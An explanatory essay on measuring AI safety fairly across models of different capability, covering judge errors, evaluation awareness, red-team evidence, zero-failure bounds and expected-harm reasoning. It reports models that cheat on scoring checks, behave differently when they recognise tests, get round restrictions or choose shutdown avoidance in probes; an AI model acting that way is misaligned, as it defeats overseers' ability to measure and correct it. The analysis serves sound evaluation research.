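Weak or narrowly trained models are especially likely to confuse a judge. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. They trained four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, with four settings for each dataset. After every round of training, they gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts, and Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify content, judged the answers. The table shows results for the most accurate version of Qwen3-4B from each dataset with checkable answers.

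| Training data | Required answer | Accuracy on the task, before and after | Answers judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 27.0% |
| School science (ARC) | One letter | 78% → 87% | 48.7% |
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | True or false | 87% → 90% | 5.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | Worked solution | 58% → 73% | 8.5% |
| Advanced science | Explanation and answer | 29% → 75% | 14.2% |

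The 48.7% probably overstates how much more dangerous the model became after training on ARC's school science questions. Models trained on ARC often answered safety prompts with a single letter, as they had learned to do in training, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. When a supposed murderer asked a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions for help destroying evidence, it replied "FALSE", which Llama Guard also judged unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge mistook a lack of capability for a lack of safety. They don't estimate how much of the 48.7% is error, and a one-word answer can occasionally do harm, for example by agreeing with a bigoted claim.

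Scores from Llama Guard and a second judge, which decides whether a model complied with the request, agreed more closely for larger models, perhaps because smaller models' answers are less coherent. With only four models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a judge validated on large models may be less reliable on small ones. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the two judges could disagree about whether safety improved or worsened during training.

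Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the answers with the harm rate. They measured it with GPT-2. Incoherent text has high perplexity, so a high value is a reason to check the judge's decisions. Evaluators could also count incoherent answers as a separate category. With agents, incoherence usually lowers the harm rate instead, as incompetence did in *WASP*.

### Models that recognise a test

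Suppose two models each comply with 10% of harmful requests when they believe the situation is real and with 2% when they recognise a test. If one recognises 10% of tests and the other 80%, their measured compliance rates are 9.2% and 3.6%, although they would behave identically in real use.

Whether larger models recognise tests more often is disputed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recognition rises with size as a power law, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The evidence is weaker than it would usually be with 15 models, because two of the four model families had only two sizes and one had a single size. The researchers also left Qwen models out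 of the main analysis because they didn't follow the trend. Finally, they used the best result from any of a model's layers, which gives larger models more chances of a high score because they usually have more layers.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, examined more sizes within each model family and found no general power law relating evaluation awareness to model size. Evaluation awareness sometimes fell as models grew. The layer where its signal was clearest also changed, from late layers in small Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models to early layers in large ones.

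The broadest study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), asked 37 open models of up to 32 billion parameters directly which conversations in a set were tests, instead of probing them. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than guessing, which would score an AUROC of 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07, while instruction tuning, which teaches a model to act as an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family.

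Some of this apparent recognition is only sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which ordinary requests could look like benchmark questions and test requests could look like casual chat, the score of one 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fell from 0.676 to 0.508. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that, among six models, the smaller ones rely on format and the larger ones rely more on reasoning about the context. If this holds generally, rewriting a benchmark to look like ordinary chat will disguise it from weak models better than from strong ones.

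It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests averaged 18.0% across 35 models. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The first drop might mean that models behave better when they know about a test, but perhaps any added remark about the situation makes these models more cautious. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that benchmark scores overstate safety.

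These experiments used open models much smaller than frontier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Evaluators can report harm rates separately for cases in which a model mentions being tested, but the model may recognise other tests without saying so. Manek's probes showed stronger signs of recognition than the models' behaviour did.

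### Tasks and attackers at the wrong level

A test has a floor effect when its tasks are so hard that nearly every score is close to zero. Suppose two weak agents attempt 80% and 20% of harmful requests but succeed at only 1% of what they attempt. On 100 requests, they would complete an average of 0.8 and 0.2 harmful tasks. More than a third of the time, both would complete none, and the test would show no difference between them even though one attempts four times as many harmful requests as the other.

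The effect of a ceiling on a comparison depends on whether ability or restraint has reached its limit. If both agents can do every task easily, the test measures restraint well, because the agents complete whatever they attempt. But if nearly every agent refuses everything, or none refuses anything, as with the coding agents that controlled a robot arm, refusal rates can't rank them. Evaluators can run a small pilot with the weakest and strongest models and drop the tasks on which neither ability nor restraint varies.

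A model may also score near the floor because the evaluator set it up badly. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic acknowledged that its setup may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially on tasks with external tools. A model that struggles with unfamiliar tools will complete fewer harmful tasks and look safer. Using an identical setup for every model doesn't solve this, since the setup may suit one model better than another. A fairer rule is to spend the same time and money on finding a good setup for each model, and to use harmless tasks to check that the setup works.

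Automated attackers raise a similar problem. An attacker less capable than the model it attacks may fail because of its own limits. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to judge what such a failure is worth. Let q₁ be the chance that the attack succeeds on an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds on an acceptably safe one. Each independent failure then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by

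(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a single failed attack multiplies the odds by 9. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 85%, the factor is only 1.5, because the attack works on almost anything. For a weak attacker with a q₁ of 5% and a q₀ of 1%, the factor is 1.04, so a failed attack is almost no evidence.

Kaur recommends estimating q₁ with a positive control, a reference model that the evaluator knows can produce the harmful output. When comparing models of different capability, the control needs to be about as capable as the model of interest, because an attacker that nearly always succeeds against a small unsafe model may rarely succeed against a large one.

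A comparison can also measure an attacker's effort instead of their success. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably under identical test conditions. Cost still distinguishes models when a persistent attacker could eventually jailbreak all of them, although it depends on the attacker's skill.

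### How schools compare pupils in different grades

Educational testing has a name for what goes wrong when a judge, a task or an attacker treats two models differently. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the property have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to:

P(result | θ, group) = P(result | θ)

where θ is the property that the test is meant to measure. A wordy mathematics problem breaks this condition if pupils who are still learning the language do worse on it than equally good mathematicians who speak it fluently. In item response theory, the difficulty b and discrimination a of a question must be the same in every group. If a is 1 and a question's difficulty is 0 for one group and 1 for another, pupils with an ability of 0 have a 50% chance in the first group and a 27% chance in the second.

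A safety test is invariant if two equally restrained models have the same chance of a "safe" result on each prompt. A prompt violates invariance if only a strong model can understand its danger or recognise that it is artificial.

Schools also have to compare pupils who can't sensibly take the same exam. Ten-year-olds would get most questions wrong on an exam for fifteen-year-olds, and the older pupils would get nearly everything right on the younger ones' exam. Test designers therefore include some of the same questions in the exams for neighbouring grades. They might first analyse each grade separately and set the average pupil's ability to zero for each grade.

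| Shared question | Difficulty for grade 4 | Difficulty for grade 5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The questions are identical, so the first three suggest that the average pupil in grade 5 is one unit more able. Adding 1.0 to the grade 5 scores puts both grades on one scale. Question 4 doesn't fit, perhaps because it covers a topic that older pupils have forgotten. The designers would probably leave it out of the link. They can connect grade 5 to grade 6 in the same way, but errors build up. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, a chain of five links has a standard error of about 0.22.

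Evaluators could build a similar chain from small models to frontier models, in which neighbouring groups of models share tasks of intermediate difficulty. They would need harmless tasks to link the models' abilities and harmful ones to link their restraint. The harmful tasks are the harder part because evaluators can't assume that they all measure the same kind of restraint. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently.

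Statistical adjustment also needs overlap, which means that the groups must share some range of capability. Without it, the conclusion can depend on which line the evaluator chooses to fit. Suppose older models with index scores of 110 and 120 complete 10% and 15% of harmful tasks, and a new model that scores 160 completes 45%. A straight line through the older results predicts 35% for the new model, so it looks 10 percentage points worse than expected. A straight line on the logit scale fits the older results equally well but predicts 53%, so the new model looks 8 percentage points better than expected.

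More data on old models would not help unless some of them were closer to 160. The developer could instead test smaller models that had the same safety training as the new one, or give the new model less time to reason so that its ability falls within the older models' range. Limiting reasoning time might also change the model's restraint, so the evaluator would have to measure attempts as well as completions. If the models' ability ranges do not overlap, it is safer to report only the two absolute rates, without the adjusted one.

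### What zero failures can show

Very safe models may produce no failures at all in a test. If the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. A model with no failures could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or about one in 174. If its true rate were 0.1%, it would have no failures 59% of the time.

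A clean result, meaning no harmful responses, is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. On 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harmful responses is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

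Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more data than setting a bound on the failure rate of one. An evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% failure rate. With AdvBench, the chance of detecting that difference is about 23%.

These figures assume independent prompts, but benchmark prompts often come in families with similar wording. If there are m prompts in each family and the correlation within a family is r, the effective number of prompts is roughly

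n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures rises to about 1.1%.

Capability affects the bound too. Suppose a weak and a strong agent each complete none of 100 harmful tasks. The upper bound on the rate of completed harm is about 3% for both. But suppose harmless versions of the tasks show that the weak agent could have done only 10 of them and the strong agent 90. The upper bounds on how often they do harm when able are then 26% and 3.3%, so the strong agent's result is much better evidence of restraint.

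A bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble ordinary users' requests. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur could not check this because there is no large public collection of attacks.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The main results over 25 scenarios are as follows.

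| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The tracker gives good evidence that the models at the top and bottom behave very differently in these scenarios. Each scenario must have had several runs, because with one run each the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4%. But runs of the same scenario are likely to resemble one another. Even if the 25 scenarios counted as only 25 independent trials, the margin of error for Gemini 3.8 Flash would be about 19 points either way, and its rate would still be far above the leaders' rates.

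The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models is much less certain. If every scenario has the same number of runs, one scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 points to its cheating rate, which is more than the gap. If the runs were fully independent, an evaluator would need about 340 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.3-point difference.

Another benchmark shows the same broad pattern but different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports October results from CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, and Gemini and Grok reached 75% and 78%. Opus cheats much less than Grok on both benchmarks, but its rate is nearly three times as high on CheatBench as on the other benchmark, so a cheating rate depends on the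 set of scenarios as well as the model.

The tracker's rates also don't show whether the leaders cheat less because of better safety training or greater ability. The leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, also make some of the most capable models. Greater ability could lower the cheating rate, because an agent that can do a task honestly has less need to cheat, or raise it, because finding a loophole takes skill. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that models often learn to cheat when training rewards them for passing a check, but the cheating rates alone can't confirm this explanation for any particular model.

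The share of cheating that is detected may also vary with capability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to find cheating in its own tests and describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. It also warns that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise presents its figures as what its tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was very good at spotting clear-cut cheating on programming tasks. Subtle cases are the most likely to distort a comparison between weak and strong models.

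In the tracker's prompt injection results, a model counts as compromised if any of up to 15 attacks succeeds. This happened 2.3% of the time for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attack on a model had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.16% for Argon and 17% for Nemotron. Nemotron's rate is 41 times Argon's over 15 attacks but would be more than 100 times as high for a single attack. The 15-attack rates are therefore not comparable with success rates from a test that allows one attempt.

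Several additions would make it possible to adjust the cheating rates for capability. Gray Swan could publish the number of runs and cheats in each scenario, along with the judge's error rates for each model in a sample that people have checked. It could also run every scenario in two further versions, one with the loophole closed, to measure whether the model can do the task honestly, and one with permission to use the loophole, to measure whether the model can find it. Suppose the results looked like this:

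| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats in the ordinary version | 5% | 20% |
| Uses the loophole when allowed | 10% | 95% |
| Cheating as a share of ability to cheat | 50% | 21% |
| Completes the task with the loophole closed | 30% | 90% |

Model A cheats less often, but it seems much more likely to cheat when it can, perhaps partly because it usually can't do the task honestly. The fairest comparison of restraint would use only the scenarios in which both models can do the task honestly and can find the loophole, although this selection favours easier scenarios. Few of the 25 scenarios might qualify, so Gray Swan would probably need to add more at a difficulty both models can handle.

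## When does the total amount of harm matter more than the adjusted rate?

A rate, adjusted or not, leaves out how much people use a model and how much damage each failure does. Anyone who wants to know how much harm a model will cause needs both. Safety engineers usually start from

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × severity

Exposure is the number of opportunities for failure, the failure rate is the share of those opportunities that end in failure, and severity is the average harm per failure. Here are two invented models, an old one and its successor.

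| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1 million | 50 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failures a year | 100 | 500 |
| Harm per failure | 1 unit | 5 units |
| Total harm a year | 100 units | 2,500 units |
| Harm per million tasks | 100 units | 50 units |

The new model fails a tenth as often per task, but it causes five times as many failures in total and 25 times as much harm. A customer with a fixed amount of work is better off with the new model, because harm per task has halved. To keep total harm at 100 units, the developer would have had to cut the failure rate 250-fold, to 1 in 2.5 million.

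Greater capability can easily move all three factors in these directions. People give more work to a model that makes fewer mistakes, and they check the work less. They also trust it with harder jobs and wider permissions, so a mistake can now delete a company's database instead of just spoiling a draft email. Severity won't necessarily rise, though, because a more capable model may also notice and repair its mistakes.

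Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, is a similar case. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin, but also that it likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The LessWrong post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes both statements, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* treats the combination as one of the most important points in the card.

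Another passage reproduced in the post *claude mythos preview system card* helps explain the apparent contradiction. Anthropic's staff found the model so reliable that they used it broadly, often with more access and less human interaction than they had allowed earlier models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) adds that the model's skill at software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at getting round restrictions. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic didn't publish a number for each factor, so the rating is a judgement that fits the formula rather than a result calculated from it.

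### Choosing the unit of exposure

The formula needs a unit of exposure, and for AI agents the choice of unit can change which model ranks as safer. An agent works through a task in steps, such as opening a file or running a command. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10 steps and 63% over 1,000, using the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose Model A fails on 0.1% of steps and needs 1,000 steps to finish a job, while Model B fails on 0.5% of steps but needs only 100 for the same job. Model A is five times safer per step, but Model B is safer per job, with a 39% chance of at least one failure against 63% for Model A.

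Failures at different steps probably aren't independent. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may fail at many steps of one task and at none in the next. Fewer tasks then contain a failure than the formula predicts. Measuring the failure rate per task directly avoids assuming independence, but the tasks have to be comparable. If a developer gives each new model longer tasks than the last, the rate per task can rise even as the rate per step falls.

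Road safety has the same difficulty. Between 1950 and 1972, deaths on American roads fell by 40% relative to distance driven, from about 7.2 to 4.3 per 100 million vehicle miles. But Americans drove so much more that deaths per 100,000 people rose from about 22 to 26. The annual total rose from about 33,000 to nearly 55,000, partly because the population had also grown.

Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers usually use crashes per mile. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes per mile, and about 80% fewer crashes with any injury, than human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence that a mile of city driving is safer with Waymo's system, though the company did the analysis itself.

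The comparison depends on the unit. Taxis drive some of their miles without a passenger. If that share were 40% for a driverless taxi, an 80% reduction in injury crashes per vehicle mile would be a reduction of about 67% per mile with a passenger. The reduction per inhabitant could be even smaller if cheap taxis led people to travel more. At the national rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would have led to only one or two deaths over Waymo's whole distance, which is too few to compare the two on fatalities.

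In aviation, the choice between distance and journeys decides whether flying is safer than driving. A widely reprinted set of British figures from about 2000 gives these numbers of passenger deaths:

| | Per billion journeys | Per billion hours | Per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 4.3 | 11 | 0.4 |
| Car | 40 | 130 | 3.1 |
| Air | 117 | 31 | 0.05 |

Flying was about 60 times safer than driving per kilometre but almost three times as dangerous per journey. The figures imply an average car journey of 13 km and an average flight of over 2,000 km, so the per-journey rates compare very different trips. Someone travelling from London to Edinburgh wants to know the risk of that trip by each means. Even the rate per kilometre is a poor guide to that risk, because many fatal air accidents happen around take-off and landing, and a short flight has as many take-offs and landings as a long one.

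Some stages of an agent's task may be riskier than others, as take-off and landing are for a flight. If most serious failures happen when an agent first gets access to a live system, dividing failures by steps will make long tasks look safe just because they contain many harmless steps. For choosing between two models, the fairest unit is usually a completed job of the kind the user needs. A team that monitors agents may care more about failures per hour, since an agent that works ten times as fast with the same failure rate per job produces ten times as many failures during a shift. A regulator protecting the public may want failures per resident, much as a family choosing a city wants crime per resident.

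### From a small test to a billion uses

The failure rate is harder to measure than the exposure. A test with a few hundred prompts can miss a behaviour that will appear every day once millions of people use the model, and finding no failures puts only a loose upper bound on the rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from small tests.

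Because a model's answers vary, even a prompt that it usually refuses has some chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for n prompts, and the model answers each prompt once, then

chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 prompts each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of jailbreaking a model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The danger can therefore be high even when no single prompt is a reliable jailbreak.

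A few prompts often account for much of the risk, and a large deployment will include worse prompts than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how bad those worse prompts will be. They take the ten test prompts with the highest probabilities of a harmful response, convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They then extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

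For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 0.034% and the worst of 1,000 has 1.8%. The values of −ln p are about 8 and 4, so the value halves when the number of prompts increases tenfold. If the pattern continues, it will be 2 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 14% and 37%. A developer who had seen nothing above 2% in testing could expect some users to find a prompt that works more than a third of the time.

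The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts, and the researchers measured how likely Claude models from 2024 were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

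A second experiment covered ordinary use. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

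These forecasts are useful for planning but too rough for a close comparison of models. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, made from 1,000 prompts, were typically off by a factor of about 20. The largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, while popular models handle billions of queries a day. The method also assumes that the prompts in the test and in real use come from the same source. That assumption becomes less reliable the faster capability rises, because users try new tasks on a more capable model and attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

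A forecast also provides only a number, and developers need examples of the rare behaviour to judge its severity. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing such examples, which should show the behaviour and be responses that the model could realistically give. None of the training methods from earlier work beat a simple baseline, in which researchers collect real cases by repeated sampling and then train a copy of the model on them. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses, the baseline requires generating about a million responses for each real case.

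Developers can measure common failures in real use instead. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The tests therefore overstated how often those models would ignore a warning. Still, models that scored better in the tests tended to do better in production. A test like this can be good enough to rank models by failure rate but give the wrong rate for the expected harm formula.

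### Why larger accidents must be rarer

Multiplying by average severity treats 1,000 accidents that each kill one person as equal to one accident that kills 1,000. Industrial regulators often want to keep the two apart. They use a frequency-consequence curve, or F-N curve, which shows how often a chemical plant or a dam is likely to have an accident that kills N people or more. A plant is acceptable if its curve stays below a limit of the form

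F(N) = C / Nᵃ

where C sets how strict the limit is and a sets how fast it tightens for larger accidents. If a is 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. If a is 2, they must be a hundred times as rare.

Under British guidance from 2001, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years at a site. Analysts usually extend this limit to other sizes by requiring accidents with ten times as many deaths to be ten times rarer. The traditional Dutch guideline requires them to be 100 times rarer. It allows an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more deaths once in 10 million years.

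The same reasoning supports stricter limits for more capable models. Suppose a regulator accepts one failure a year from the old model in the example, which does 1 million tasks a year, so the limit is 1 failure in 1 million tasks. The new model does 50 million tasks a year and causes five times as much harm per failure. If a is 1, the regulator would accept one failure every five years from the new model, or 1 in 250 million tasks. If a is 2, the regulator would accept one every 25 years, or 1 in 1.25 billion tasks.

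Many engineers and economists object to setting *a* above 1. The Dutch guideline would accept a plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10 people. It would reject a plant with a 1 in 5 million chance each year of killing 100, although the first plant would kill five times as many people on average. A regulator who wants to save as many lives as possible should prefer the second plant.

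The reply is that a count of deaths leaves out some of the harm. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community's ability to recover, and nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. This reply is stronger for AI than for most chemical plants if the worst outcomes of AI are as bad as some researchers fear. It is weak for ordinary failures such as wrong answers or lost files, which people can usually correct.

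Large accidents are also more likely than the average failure rate suggests, because every copy of an AI model has the same flaws. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 over 50 million tasks a year could mean about 500 scattered failures every year, or it could mean no failures in nine years out of ten and 5,000 in the tenth, when a change on a popular website triggers the same mistake in thousands of copies. If each failure does the same damage, the expected harm is identical, but the second pattern is much worse on an F-N curve and much harder to detect in testing.

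No existing benchmark could confirm a limit of 1 in 250 million, so developers who want to meet such a limit have to rely partly on the other two factors. They can restrict who uses the model and limit what it can do without a person's approval. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of customers.

### Risk that is low because the model is limited

Anthropic's risk assessments separate the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. The first depends on alignment, and the second on the model's skill and the developer's monitoring and security. Readers can't tell from the final rating alone which of the two is keeping it low.

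*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and they thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't change the review's conclusions.

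A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited capability may not hold for the next model, even if better training makes that model attempt less harm. METR's 2025 review of Claude Opus 4 also relied partly on limited capabilities, and Anthropic's own risk ratings have risen since then. Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low" in April 2026, but by the time it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests, so the higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models misbehave more often.

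### Safeguards that depend on capability

Developers' safety frameworks apply the argument about severity by setting capability thresholds. A developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model much more dangerous, tests each new model for them, and applies stronger safeguards if the model has them. These tests measure absolute capability. A model that has the abilities gets the stronger safeguards even if its rate of harmful behaviour is low, because the safeguards have to protect against deliberate misuse and against failures that the tests missed.

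OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that is High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards so far to both models. Most of their alignment scores were similar to those of their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi sees similar scores as a sign of losing ground, because the problem is getting harder. This worry fits the formula for expected harm, in which the same failure rate causes more harm if exposure or severity has grown.

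Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for regular reports on the overall level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers automated AI research, new biological and chemical weapons, and misalignment, and revised the company's thresholds for the first two. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* points out that misalignment gets a more formal treatment than the other two dangers. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regards the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time rather than a set of binding commitments.

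Thresholds are simpler than an F-N curve, but they depend on knowing when a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high. They also show that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can require a lot of judgement, even with good access to the evidence.

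Capability thresholds also take little direct account of how many people use a model. Two models with the same dangerous ability get the same classification even if one has a thousand users and the other has a billion. This is reasonable for harms that a single attacker could cause. But for moderate harms that add up over many users, such as those from bad medical advice, a threshold is a poor substitute for an estimate of total harm.

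### How benchmarks treat likelihood and severity

Few safety benchmarks measure severity well enough for such an estimate. In their review of 210 benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. Of those, 14 justify their scale by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the researchers' own judgement or a language model's ratings, or give no reason. Even a justified scale from 1 to 5 is of limited use in the formula unless someone has established that a 4 is, for instance, twice as bad as a 2.

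Benchmarks also tend to give each category of harm a weight that has nothing to do with how often people ask about it. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on AIR-Bench and the mix of requests in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below follows from their inputs.

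| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

(The paper prints about 1,150 and 120 for the last two categories, which doesn't match its formula.) The refusal rate is lowest for violence, but unrefused requests for sexual content are about six times as common as those for violence. Whether they do more total harm depends on how severe each failure is. A failure on self-harm would have to be about 800 times as bad as one on sexual content for the two categories to cause equal total harm. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts, which may not be true.

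Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly cost of one kind of failure. On the HarmBench benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of attempts to make it reproduce copyrighted text. They assume a platform with 3.6 million queries a year, of which 1% are attacks of this kind, which gives about 216 failures a year. If 0.2% of the failures lead to a lawsuit and the average award is $31,591, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year. With an unusually high award of $2.9 million, it is over $1 million. Most of these inputs are rough guesses, and the 1% covers jailbreak attempts of every kind, so it probably overstates attacks aimed at copyrighted text. The estimate is still useful because readers can see each guess and replace any they disagree with.

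### The case against totals

A total can make a model look worse just because more people use it. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, and graded the responses against standards that clinicians use. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a good standard in 12.5% of cases involving suicide attempts that caused an injury. After weighting by usage and severity, the researchers estimated that the GPT model's potential harm was about 14 times that of the Claude model.

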